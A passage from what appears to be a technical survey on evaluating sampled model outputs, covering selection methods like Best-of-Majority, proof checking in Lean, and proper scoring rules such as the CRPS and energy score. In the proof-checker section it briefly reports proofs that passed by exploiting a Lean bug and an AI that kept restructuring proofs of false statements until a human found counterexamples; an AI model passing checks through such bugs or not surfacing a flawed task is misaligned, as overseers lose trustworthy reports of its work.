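Some users, such as a programmer who looks at three suggestions, can try more than one answer. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that draws N samples, may submit k of them, and succeeds if any submitted answer is correct. The paper also calls this pass@k, but here a selector chooses the k answers, whereas the usual pass@k estimator assumes they are chosen at random.

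Majority voting can provably fail however many samples it uses. If it selects the k most common answers, and k wrong answers are each more common than the correct one, the wrong answers take all k places. Weighting the votes by a judge's scores doesn't prevent this in the worst case, even if the judge is perfect, because a partly correct answer that is common enough can still outweigh a rare correct one.

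Best-of-N, which submits the k answers with the highest judge scores out of N samples, has a different weakness in that it can fail more often as N grows. Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to answers that make up 0.1% of the samples and is right about everything else. Its mean squared error is only 0.001, but 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one of those answers. Di and colleagues prove that, for a judge with mean squared error ε², the worst-case failure rate of best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(Nε²/k) until it reaches a constant. The normal model above doesn't show this problem because it assumes that the judge is equally reliable at every score.

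Best-of-Majority first discards answers that appear too rarely, then submits the k highest-scored answers that remain. Suppose the correct answer makes up 5% of samples and the method keeps only answers at least that common. If the judge's mean squared error is 0.1, wrong answers that it gives full marks can make up at most 10% of samples. At most two such answers can survive the first step, so three submissions will include the correct answer as long as the judge scores it correctly.

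More generally, if the correct answer has probability p, the worst-case failure rate is at most of order √(ε²/(pk)), plus the judge's error on the correct answer. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and extra samples don't make it worse. In Di and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, the method also beat voting and best-of-N. But the bound is useful only if ε² is well below pk. With one submission and a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples, the judge's mean squared error has to be far below 0.001.

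### When the oracle's lead is partly noise

A selector can also seem to recover too little because the oracle's score is too high. Suppose five models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, and an evaluator draws 16 samples from each. The most successful model will get about three correct on average, or 19%. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, makes an oracle that picks the highest-scoring model for each problem appear almost twice as good as any of the five, although they are identical.

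Cakiroglu and colleagues measured this effect in five copies of one model, where chance alone reproduced most of the oracle's 11.3-point lead. When they used half of the responses to choose a copy and the other half to score it, the lead fell to 2.0 points. With 64 new responses per copy, the lead was 5.8 points, of which chance could explain 4.7. They also built systems to choose a copy based on the problem, but none produced a detectable gain. In a control experiment, they gave the copies real differences that a system could predict from the problem, and one system recovered 7.9 of 14.6 points. A small real advantage may still exist in the original copies, because the tests detected a true five-point lead only about half the time.

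Their oracle chooses among models, but the same thing can happen when an oracle chooses among samples using noisy ratings. If four responses are equally good, the highest-rated one still scores above average, and no selector can recover that difference. Landesberg's reference scores measure quality imperfectly, so the judges may have captured more of the real gain than the figures suggest. Exact grading, as on AIME, avoids this problem.

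### Formal proof checkers

When a deployed system can run a proof checker such as Lean on every sample, coverage is close to the success rate users get. It doesn't account for the compute used by the attempts or any errors in the formal statement.

Finding a proof can take many attempts. A theorem that the model proves in 1% of attempts takes 100 attempts on average, and one that it can't prove uses every attempt allowed. For software, the system has to write a program and also prove it correct. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for 189 tasks in Lean, with up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct and another 50 to prove it wrong. The models proved only 15% and 19% of the programs correct, respectively. Another 60% and 53% passed the tests, but the models could prove them neither correct nor wrong. Stronger models released since then would probably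 prove more, but a system that submits only proven programs will still discard some correct ones.

Errors in the statement are harder to notice, because Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, which can silently change a problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as theorems with counterexamples. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so a model could prove any conclusion from them.

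The checking software can have faults too. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let some incomplete proofs appear to succeed, and at least three proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. A system that samples many times has more chances to produce a proof that exploits such a bug, just as it has more chances to produce a wrong program that passes its tests.

AI review of the statements may not be enough. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory in Lean, had three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI. The AI kept restructuring its proofs when it got stuck, and only a human who constructed counterexamples noticed that the statements were wrong. The project recommends that a person check every statement before the AI tries to prove it.

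## Proper scores for samples of vectors

A proof checker can verify a sampled proof, but no checker can verify a forecast of tomorrow's temperature or a car's path when the forecast is made, because several outcomes are still possible. An evaluator can instead wait for the outcome and score the whole set of samples against it. The Brier score does this for yes/no events and is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. Statisticians have extended it to single numbers, and then to vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the coordinates of a path.

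### Scoring a single number

The usual score for a single number is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If y is the outcome and X and X′ are two independent samples from the forecast, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average over all the samples the model could produce. In words, it is the average distance from a sample to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples. Lower is better. If the model always gives the same number, the samples are no distance apart and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

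Subtracting the distance between samples does not reward spreading them out, as an example with two samples shows. Suppose the outcome is 10 degrees and the samples are 12 and 17. Their average distance from the outcome is 4.5 and half the gap between them is 2.5, so the score is 2, the distance from the outcome to the closer sample. If the further sample moves from 17 to 30, the average distance rises to 11 and half the gap rises to 9, so the score is still 2. With samples of 7 and 12, on either side of the outcome, both quantities are 2.5 and the score is 0. In general, the score for two samples is the smaller of their distances from the outcome if both lie on the same side of it, and zero if they lie on opposite sides.

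This calculation is valid only for independent samples, because a forecaster who chose the two samples together could straddle every outcome by placing one very low and the other very high. Independent samples from a distribution that is centred correctly but far too wide still fall on the same side of the outcome about half the time, and then even the closer one is usually far from it.

For outcomes that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average error alone ranks forecasts in the wrong order: 1.13 for samples from the true distribution and 0.80 for samples that are all at the mean. The CRPS subtracts 0.56 from the first figure and nothing from the second, which leaves 0.56 and 0.80. More generally, a forecast with the correct mean and a standard deviation of s has an expected CRPS of

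(√(2s² + 2) − s)/√π,

which is lowest at s = 1. A standard deviation of 1.41, the best choice for the minimum over very many samples, scores 0.58, and a standard deviation of 3 scores 0.83.

The CRPS is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean. For each threshold z, the forecast gives a probability F(z) that the outcome is at most z. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, give the standard result that the CRPS is the Brier score for this yes/no event, integrated over all thresholds. Each Brier score is best on average when F(z) is the true probability, so the CRPS is best on average when F(z) is right at every threshold, which determines the whole distribution.

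### The energy score

The *energy score* replaces the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two vectors, written ‖·‖. For a forecast distribution P,

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

For a path of twelve positions in the plane, each distance is the square root of the sum of 24 squared coordinate differences. For a vector with one coordinate, the energy score is the CRPS.

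An evaluator can estimate the energy score from samples alone, without a formula for their probabilities. This also makes the score useful for training. *ESP* (2026) trains a robot controller with it because the controller can generate actions but can't calculate how likely each one was.

The proof that the energy score is strictly proper compares any forecast P with the true distribution Q. If Y and Y′ are independent outcomes from Q, the expected score of P is E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖. A forecast of Q itself would get E‖Y − Y′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖, which is ½E‖Y − Y′‖. The difference between the two is

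½(2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖).

The quantity in brackets is the *energy distance* between P and Q (some authors use this name for its square root). It compares the distances between forecasts and outcomes with the distances among forecasts and among outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same, as *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (2026) explains in justifying its training loss. Any wrong forecast therefore has a worse expected score than the true distribution.

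The one-dimensional case helps to explain why this holds. For single numbers, the energy distance is twice the squared difference between the forecast and true values of F(z), integrated over all thresholds z, so it is zero only if F(z) is right at every threshold. For vectors, the straight-line distance between two points is proportional to the gap between their positions along a direction, averaged over all directions. The energy distance is therefore proportional to the average of the one-dimensional energy distances along those directions. It is zero only if P and Q have the same distribution along every direction, which implies that P and Q are identical, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold.

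Squaring the distances would remove this property. The average squared distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average squared distance between samples, equals the squared distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome, so the spread of the samples no longer affects the score. Raising the distances to any power above 0 and below 2 keeps the score strictly proper. Other measures of distance need checking. The software library pastax, which scores trajectory forecasts, lets users substitute their own measure, such as distance over the Earth's surface, but its documentation warns that the resulting score may not be proper.

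### The junction again

At the junction, the car goes straight with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns, and the model predicts going straight with probability q. Take the distance between the two outcomes as 1. If the car goes straight, the average distance from a sample to the outcome is 1 − q. Two samples differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and half of that is q(1 − q). The energy score is then

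(1 − q) − q(1 − q) = (1 − q)².

If the car turns, the same steps give q². These are the two values of the Brier score, so the expected energy score is (q − 0.9)² + 0.09.

| Forecast | Chance of going straight | Misses with six samples | Expected energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 5.3% | 0.090 |
| Best for the minimum over six samples | 0.61 | 0.8% | 0.175 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 1.6% | 0.250 |
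| Always straight | 1.00 | 10% | 0.100 |

The minimum over six samples ranks the coin toss above the true probabilities, while the energy score ranks it last. The energy score is also in the same units as the data, so if the two paths end 20 metres apart, every score in the last column is 20 times larger and the true forecast scores 1.8 metres.

The energy score stays proper when there is a third outcome. The minimum over two samples doesn't, although it also equalled the Brier score at this junction. Suppose again that the car goes straight with probability 60%, turns right with 30% and left with 10%, and that all three outcomes are equally far apart. The energy score is then half of Brier's original score for several categories. The true forecast gets 0.270, and the forecast that leaves out the left turn gets 0.278.

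### Other proper scores

The *logarithmic score* is −log f(y), where f(y) is the forecast's probability density at the outcome y, or the probability of y if there is a fixed list of possible outcomes. It is the negative log-likelihood, and it is strictly proper. A simulator's exact density is often unavailable. Zhou and colleagues recommend fitting a simulator by likelihood whenever its exact density is available, and using the energy score otherwise. *MoveBench* doesn't use the logarithmic score because it compares many kinds of model, including some that predict a single location and some whose density is too hard to compute.

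*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) warns that estimating the density from bumps around the samples is fragile when the outcome falls in the tails of the forecast, because the score can then depend heavily on the width of the bumps. For example, suppose every sample of a distance is one metre from the outcome and the bumps are normal distributions. The estimated score is 2.2 if the bumps' standard deviation is 0.5 metres and 11.8 if it is 0.2 metres.

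The logarithmic score also does not reward a forecast for being close to the outcome. If the outcome is 10 metres, a forecast that is certain of 10.1 and a forecast that is certain of 50 both get an infinite penalty, whereas the CRPS is 0.1 for the first and 40 for the second. Pic and colleagues note that forecasts fitted with the logarithmic score can be too wide because the score is very sensitive to outliers.

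The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* uses only the forecast's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together:

log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The second part is the squared distance from the outcome to the mean, measured in standard deviations. A forecaster could reduce it by widening the forecast, but log det Σ would then rise. This score is proper, unlike the average of AMD and AMV for pedestrian forecasts, which is also meant to balance distance against spread. For a position in the plane with a true standard deviation of σ in each direction and a forecast standard deviation of s, the expected score is 4 log s + 2σ²/s², which is lowest at s = σ. Changing the unit of length adds the same constant to every forecast's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

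The Dawid–Sebastiani score isn't strictly proper, because forecasts with the same mean and covariance get the same score. Suppose a car ends up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right of a kerb, with equal probability. A normal distribution centred on the kerb, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, gets the same score as the true distribution, even though it makes the kerb the most likely place for the car. The CRPS is 6.0 metres for the normal distribution and 5.0 metres for the true one. The Dawid–Sebastiani score also requires more samples than coordinates, because otherwise the covariance matrix can't be inverted, so a path with 24 coordinates needs at least 25 samples.

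*Kernel scores* are a large family that includes the energy score. They replace distance with some other measure h of how much two outcomes differ:

E h(X, y) − ½E h(X, X′).

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, h must be symmetric, and for any set of points with weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to zero, the sum of aᵢaⱼh(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must not be positive. The proof for the energy score relies on this condition. The gap between the expected scores of a forecast P and the truth Q is minus half of such a sum, where the weights are the differences between the probabilities under P and Q, which always add up to zero. The score is strictly proper if the sum is zero only when P and Q are the same. A kernel score can compare any objects, including ones that aren't vectors, as long as we can find a suitable h for them.

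One common choice is h = −exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), which Allen (2023) describes in *Weighted scoringRules*, a guide to software for computing such scores. Because h levels off as points move apart, a single outlying sample has little effect on the score. However, a forecast that misses by 50 units scores almost the same as one that misses by 5, so the evaluator has to choose the unit carefully.

The *variogram score* looks at the differences between components. Scheuerer and Hamill proposed it in 2015 because the energy score responds only weakly to errors in how components vary together. For each pair of components i and j, it compares the predicted average difference with the observed difference:

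the sum over pairs of wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)².

The evaluator can use the weights wᵢⱼ to emphasise some pairs, such as nearby places on a map. The value of p is often 0.5. The score is also a kernel score, where h is the weighted sum of squared gaps between the differences in one vector and those in the other.

### Two thermometers that always agree

Suppose two neighbouring thermometers both read 0 degrees or both read 1 degree, with equal probability. One forecast is this true distribution, which gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) probability 1/2 each. In a second forecast, the thermometers are independent, so (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/4 each. Each thermometer is equally likely to read 0 or 1 under both forecasts, so a score computed one thermometer at a time can't distinguish the forecasts, and the CRPS is 0.25 for both.

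For the true forecast, a sample is equally likely to be at the outcome or √2 away from it, so the average distance is 0.707. The average distance between two samples is also 0.707, and subtracting half of it leaves an energy score of 0.354. For the independent forecast, a sample is 0, 1 or √2 away from the outcome, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average distance to the outcome and the average distance between two samples are both 0.854, so the energy score is 0.427.

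| Forecast | CRPS, averaged over the thermometers | Energy score | Variogram score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Independent thermometers | 0.25 | 0.427 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Truth plus 5 degrees | 4.75 | 6.72 | 0 | infinite |
| Always (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0 | infinite |

The variogram score also penalizes this error. The true difference between the thermometers is always 0, but the independent forecast predicts an average difference of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5² = 0.25. However, a forecast that is 5 degrees too warm everywhere gets the same perfect score as the truth, because adding a constant to both components doesn't change their difference. A forecast that always predicts (0, 0) also gets a perfect score. The variogram score is proper, like all kernel scores, but these ties mean it isn't strictly proper.

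The gap of 0.073 in the energy score is fairly small for such a basic mistake. A forecast that keeps the two thermometers equal but gives (1, 1) a probability of 73% instead of 50% scores about as badly.

Bay, Mu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this test in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*. Their first forecast was a set of epidemic curves simulated from a standard random model in which people become infected and then recover. They made a second forecast by shuffling the values among these curves at each time point. Shuffling keeps the same values at each time point, but the resulting curves jump up and down as no epidemic does. Each forecast had 100 curves of 60 time points. They scored both forecasts against a new run of the original model and repeated this 200 times.

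They used the energy score and the weighted interval score, which is common in epidemic forecasting. The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS at each time point from a set of prediction intervals, and the evaluator then averages over time. The two forecasts had the same weighted interval scores, but the original model had a better energy score on average.

### Dividing the score over time and space

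An energy score for a whole path is a single number, so it doesn't show where or when a forecast went wrong. Pic and colleagues set out two rules for building more specific scores. If the evaluator applies the same transformation to the samples and the outcome, then scores the results with a proper score, the combined score is still proper. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper if the weights are fixed and non-negative, and it is strictly proper if at least one score with a positive weight is strictly proper.

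The simplest transformation keeps only one moment of the path. Pastax can return an energy score for the last time step, for the sum over all steps, or for each step, which shows when a forecast starts to fail. *Branch-JEPA* reports one energy score for the end point and another for the whole 60-step path. It divides the length of the whole-path vector by √60, so that both scores are in metres and a longer path doesn't automatically score worse.

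Summing scores for separate moments ignores how the moments are linked, so it can't detect Bay and colleagues' shuffled epidemics, but it can still detect errors in how the components vary together at one moment. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) trains models of turbulence this way, scoring the simulated flow at each moment and averaging over a window of time. Pic and colleagues describe intermediate choices, including energy scores for small patches of a map and for pairs of consecutive times, which respond to unrealistic jumps.

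*Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) shows how to use such scores to find faults in programs that generate artificial days of wind data. A full day is a vector of 2,880 numbers, and one hour is a vector of 120 (60 measurements of the wind's eastward part and 60 of its northward part). For each of 185 test days, the study compares the energy score of 474 artificial days with a baseline, the score of 474 real days from the training data. If the artificial days score much worse only in certain hours, the generator probably models those hours badly. If every hour scores about as well as the baseline but the full day scores worse, the generator probably gets the relationships between hours wrong.

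Adding components is another useful transformation. *A real-time regional model for COVID-19*, a study of the epidemic in Norway, used the energy score for predictions across regions and the CRPS for the national total, which is a single number. The distribution of the total depends on how the regions vary together, because independent errors partly cancel while shared errors add up. In the thermometer example, the true readings sum to 0 or 2, but the independent forecast gives a sum of 1 a probability of one half. The CRPS for each thermometer is the same under both forecasts, but the CRPS for the sum is 0.5 for the true distribution and 0.625 for the independent forecast.

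An average score over several places can give some places more influence than others. The SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, which collects predictions of how common each variant of the virus is in each US state, applies the energy score to counts of genetic sequences. According to *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026), the score grows with the number of sequences, so states that sequence more samples have more influence on a plain average. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) reports both an overall average and averages for each location and submission date, so readers can see whether a model's poor overall average comes from a few places.

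Bay and colleagues suggest dividing the energy score by the total number of cases observed, so that large and small states count more equally. This doesn't change how models rank on a single epidemic, because the divisor is the same for all of them. But over many epidemics the score is no longer proper, because the weight depends on the outcome. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to lead to 100 or 300 hospital admissions. An error counts three times as much if the total is 100, so the best-scoring forecast gives the smaller epidemic a probability of 75%. Dividing by a number fixed in advance, such as the state's population, keeps the score proper.

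The energy score can also cover several quantities at once, such as hospital admissions and deaths. Bay and colleagues stress that the curves in each sample must then come from the same simulation. Pairing admissions from one simulation with deaths from another would create combinations the model never predicted, like the mixed scenes in per-person pedestrian scores.

Comparing proper scores can also reveal a fault in a model, because different scores respond to different errors. Zhou and colleagues propose fitting a traffic simulator twice, once with the energy score and once with the variogram score. If the fits disagree, the simulator is probably wrong about how variations carry over from one moment to the next. For example, it may treat a driver's random accelerations at successive moments as unrelated. In tests on repeated drives by 11 people, fitting with the energy score predicted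 new drives better than the other tested methods that use only simulated runs. But both simulators they tested predicted too narrow a range of paths and missed prolonged disturbances.

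## Sample size, dependence and dimension in proper scores

The CRPS and the energy score are averages over all the samples a model could produce, but an evaluator has only a finite number, K. Some ways of estimating these scores from K samples are improper.

### Two ways to average the distances between samples

The average distance from a sample to the outcome is easy to estimate, but the average distance between two samples is harder. A common method sums the distances for all K² ordered pairs and divides by 2K², where the 2 accounts for the factor of one half in the formula. But K of those pairs match a sample with itself, at a distance of zero, so the average is only (K − 1)/K times what it should be. Dividing by 2K(K − 1) instead corrects this. With samples of 12 and 17 degrees and an outcome of 10, dividing by 2K² gives a score of 3.25, while dividing by 2K(K − 1) gives 2.

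Because the score subtracts this average, understating it adds a penalty on spread. At the junction where the car goes straight with probability 0.9, the expected score becomes

(q − 0.9)² + 0.09 + q(1 − q)/K.

With six samples, this score is lowest at q = 0.98. A forecast with the true probabilities scores 0.105, while one that always predicts going straight scores 0.100. With K samples, the best q is K/(K − 1) times as far from one half as the true probability, so here the best-scoring model never predicts a turn if there are five or fewer samples. For a normal distribution, the best-scoring forecast is also too narrow.

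| Samples (K) | Best-scoring q (truth 0.90) | Best-scoring standard deviation (truth 1) | Increase in a perfect forecast's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 2% |
| Any number, with the correction | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0% |

The uncorrected version equals the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each of the K samples a probability of 1/K, as Roberts (2026) points out in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*. It is therefore the right score if users will receive only that forecast, but not if the goal is to score the distribution that produced the samples.

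### Fair scores in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call a set of sampled forecasts an *ensemble* and each sample a *member*. An uncorrected score favours larger ensembles. Going from 10 members to 50 lowers a perfect forecast's score by 7%, even though the forecast distribution is the same.

The statistician Christopher Ferro and colleagues published the corrected CRPS in 2008, and in 2014 Ferro developed the general idea of a *fair* score. A fair score has its best expected value when the members behave like draws from the outcome's distribution, however many members there are.

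Many evaluations of AI weather models now use fair scores. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) uses the fair CRPS to make its 51-member main ensemble comparable with the 18-member ensemble in a cross-check. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) also reports fair versions of the Brier score and the energy score. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), however, computes the uncorrected CRPS for ten members and compares it with scores for larger ensembles, so part of any improvement from adding members comes from the estimator's bias.

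*Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) reports that energy scores kept improving up to 256 samples, with the caveat that it used the uncorrected score because no fair version seemed to exist for vectors. The same correction does work for vectors, and Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) give a fair energy score that divides by 2K(K − 1) in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*.

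Developers also use these scores to train models. Lang and colleagues trace the approach to AIFS-CRPS, a 2024 model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and list later models that adopted it, including FGN, FourCastNet 3 and Huracan. The correction matters most in training, where large ensembles often require too much computation.

The fair CRPS has one flaw as a training loss. If every member but one equals the outcome, the last member can be anywhere without changing the score. If that member is a distance a from the outcome, it adds a/K to the average error, and the between-member term subtracts the same amount. Lang and colleagues therefore follow AIFS-CRPS in using an "almost fair" CRPS, weighted 95% fair and 5% uncorrected in their experiments. At the junction with six samples, this mix would move the best forecast only from 0.900 to 0.903.

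### Samples that depend on each other

The correction works only if the samples are independent. Roberts shows this with a method that adjusts each member using the ensemble average. Starting from a perfect three-member forecast, he found the adjustment that minimized the expected fair CRPS. The score fell by 21%, from 0.564 to 0.446, although no forecast with independent members can be expected to score better than the true distribution. The adjustment made the members' spread 2.4 times what their errors justified.

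A neural network that shares information between members had the same problem on real temperature forecasts. When Roberts trained it on nine members, it had a slightly better fair CRPS than a network that processed each member separately, but its spread was about 20% too large. Its forecasts of departures from the usual temperature seemed better than the original forecasts with nine members but worse with 100.

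The evenly spaced and learned samplers in the pedestrian comparison also place their samples jointly, so the fair estimator isn't valid for them. An evaluator can still use the uncorrected estimator and treat the finished set of samples as the forecast.

### The dispute over wrong correlations

Even with a good estimator, a strictly proper score may barely change when a forecast is wrong. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, argue that the energy score responds this weakly to errors in correlation. They simulated 1,000 outcomes from a bivariate normal distribution. For each outcome, they drew 1,000 samples from the true distribution and 1,000 from one with the wrong mean, variance or correlation, then measured the percentage by which the error raised the average energy score.

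A large error in the mean multiplied the score several times over, while an error in the correlation raised it by at most 7.4%. That maximum occurs only in the extreme case where the two components are always equal and the forecast treats them as independent. With a true correlation of 0.8, the largest increase was under 4%, and a forecast correlation of 0.4 raised the score by less than 2%. A formula derived for the extreme case in more dimensions gives an increase that grows with the number of dimensions but stays below 15%.

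These limits apply only to normal distributions. For the two thermometers that always agree, a forecast that treats them as independent has an energy score 21% higher than the true forecast's.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, reply that a percentage is the wrong measure. Adding 100 to every score would make all the percentages tiny without changing which forecast wins or how reliably it wins. The difference should instead be compared with its random variation. They use the Diebold–Mariano test, which takes the difference between two forecasts' scores on each test case, averages these differences and divides by the standard error of the average. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. When test cases overlap in time, their score differences are not independent, and the test has to allow for this.

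Ziel and Berk repeated the earlier study with 512 test cases and 16,384 samples per forecast, and found the same small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by 175%. The test results for the three scores were much closer together. With a true correlation of zero, the test statistic reached about 4 at forecast correlations of 0.4 and −0.5 for the energy score, 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal distributions, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score.

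They also propose scores based on the *copula*, which describes how components vary together once each has been converted to a rank between 0 and 1. One multiplies the energy score of the copula by the average CRPS of the components. They multiply rather than add because the CRPS has units and the copula score has none, so the balance in a sum would depend on whether prices were in dollars or cents. This score rose by 12% in the example where the energy score rose by 5%, but its test statistics were lower than the energy score's, so the larger rise didn't make it better at detecting errors.

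Other studies rank the scores differently. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* that the variogram score with an exponent of 0.5 did better overall than the energy score. Ziel and Berk used an exponent of 1, which may partly explain the disagreement.

*Scoring rule nets* (Roordink and Hess, 2024) proposes *conditional CRPS*, which scores one component given the observed value of another. Conditional CRPS rose more than the energy score when the correlation was wrong, but this comparison has the same weakness as the percentages. The score also requires the forecast's conditional distributions, which are hard to estimate from a few samples.

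### How many samples and test cases are needed

In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues tested a harder situation, with many dimensions and typically 30 test cases. They built 19 kinds of error into artificial forecasts and set the size of each so that the log-likelihood would detect it 80% of the time. They measured how often other scores detected the same errors, with a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows each score's best detection rate across different numbers of samples, averaged over numbers of dimensions. Ranges cover two ways of computing the same score.

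| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in every dimension | 77–84% | 76–83% | 10% | 38% |
| Too little spread in every dimension | 45–57% | 50–61% | 78% | 31% |
| Positive correlations left out | 8–9% | 21–25% | 24% | 51% |
| One group of outcomes left out | 9% | 9–10% | 8% | 7% |

The energy score detects missing correlations more often than the CRPS, but still misses most of them. It would need hundreds or thousands of test cases to match the log-likelihood. This is compatible with Ziel and Berk's results, because a small difference is much easier to detect with 512 test cases and two dimensions. The last row is more worrying for models of traffic or text, where leaving out a whole group of outcomes is a serious error.

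Proper scores also detect errors less reliably when there are fewer samples than dimensions. In that situation, the CRPS and the energy score detected an error in the mean less than 20% of the time. Published benchmarks normally have fewer samples than dimensions. Studies using one popular electricity dataset, for example, forecast 8,880 values at once, draw 100 to 1,000 samples, and typically test on only seven periods, although the data cover 5,790 points in time. Marcotte and colleagues recommend increasing both the samples and the test cases.

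They also tried realistic solar power forecasts with 9,864 values, 100 samples and 30 test cases. The energy score always detected a forecast with all its correlations removed, which the CRPS couldn't detect. But when they added a small constant to every value, the CRPS always detected the change and the energy score detected it only 19% of the time. The constant would have cost a power company 5.1% of profit, compared with 2.3% for removing the correlations, so both scores are worth reporting.

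The number of samples needed also depends on the kind of error. Ziel and Berk simulated an event that happens in exactly one of three hours, such as a morning shower that causes a peak in electricity use. The energy score could tell the true forecast from all seven wrong ones, but the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores could not. For three of the wrong forecasts, about 1,000 samples gave nearly the full benefit. For the two hardest, even 16,384 may have been too few. One of these two had the right distribution for each hour but could predict no shower or several.

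Scoring many samples can take a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of K. A thousand samples have about 500,000 different pairs, and 16,384 have about 134 million. For single numbers, sorting the samples first avoids comparing every pair, and *FourCastNet 3* (2025) uses this to compute the CRPS in time proportional to K log K. Vectors can't be sorted this way. Ziel and Berk instead compare each sample only with the next one in the list, and the last with the first, so 16,384 samples need 16,384 distances instead of 134 million. If the samples are independent, this estimate is still unbiased, though noisier. Marcotte and colleagues found that an approximation of the energy score that takes less computation detected errors about as well as the full calculation.

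Drawing the samples can take more computation than comparing them. Pinson and Tastu describe a wind-power study with 645 dimensions and a year of hourly forecasts. Computing the average energy score took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores, with only ten samples for each hourly forecast. They note that the computation needed to sample from a normal distribution with arbitrary correlations grows with the cube of the dimension.

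### Choosing the distance

The energy score combines all components into one distance, so their units affect the result. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 2 degrees in temperature and 200 pascals in pressure. The distance is √(2² + 200²) = 200.01, so the temperature error hardly counts. In hectopascals the pressure error is 2, so the distance is 2.83 and both errors count equally. The score is strictly proper in either unit, but the two versions can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

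A common solution is to divide each component by its typical variation in past data. The evaluator has to fix the divisor in advance, as with epidemics of different sizes.

Correlated components can also make a score count the same error several times. If nine of ten components are thermometers side by side and the tenth is in another city, the squared error at the first site counts nine times. An evaluator can remove this repetition by rescaling the whole vector with the covariance matrix of past data, but this also magnifies the tiny differences between neighbouring thermometers, which may be only measurement noise.

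Lang and colleagues avoid mixing units by scoring each weather variable separately and adding up the results, so the total score can't detect a wrong relationship between, say, wind and temperature. They trained one version of their model on the energy score of the whole global map. They trained another on a score for each grid point and its nearest neighbours, plus a small share of the global score, because the local scores alone can't detect errors in how distant places vary together.

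The two versions and a third, trained on the CRPS, forecast about equally well outside the tropics. In the tropics, the version with local scores did best and the one with the global score did slightly worse than the others. In a second set of experiments, models trained on either the CRPS or the global energy score produced unrealistic small-scale patterns. Scoring large and small patterns separately helped considerably, and the weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the choice of score. These were small models at low resolution, so the results may not hold for full-size ones.

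### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

Judging forecasters by how they did before a disaster, as people often do, is misleading because it can favor those who always exaggerate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with simulations in which each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can predict and a larger random part. One forecaster predicts the first part perfectly, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to that forecast every time. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

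The largest outcomes are mostly cases where the random part happened to be high. They average about 2.06, but the good forecasts for them average only about 0.69. Adding 2.5 to the forecasts raises their average to 3.19, which is slightly closer to 2.06.

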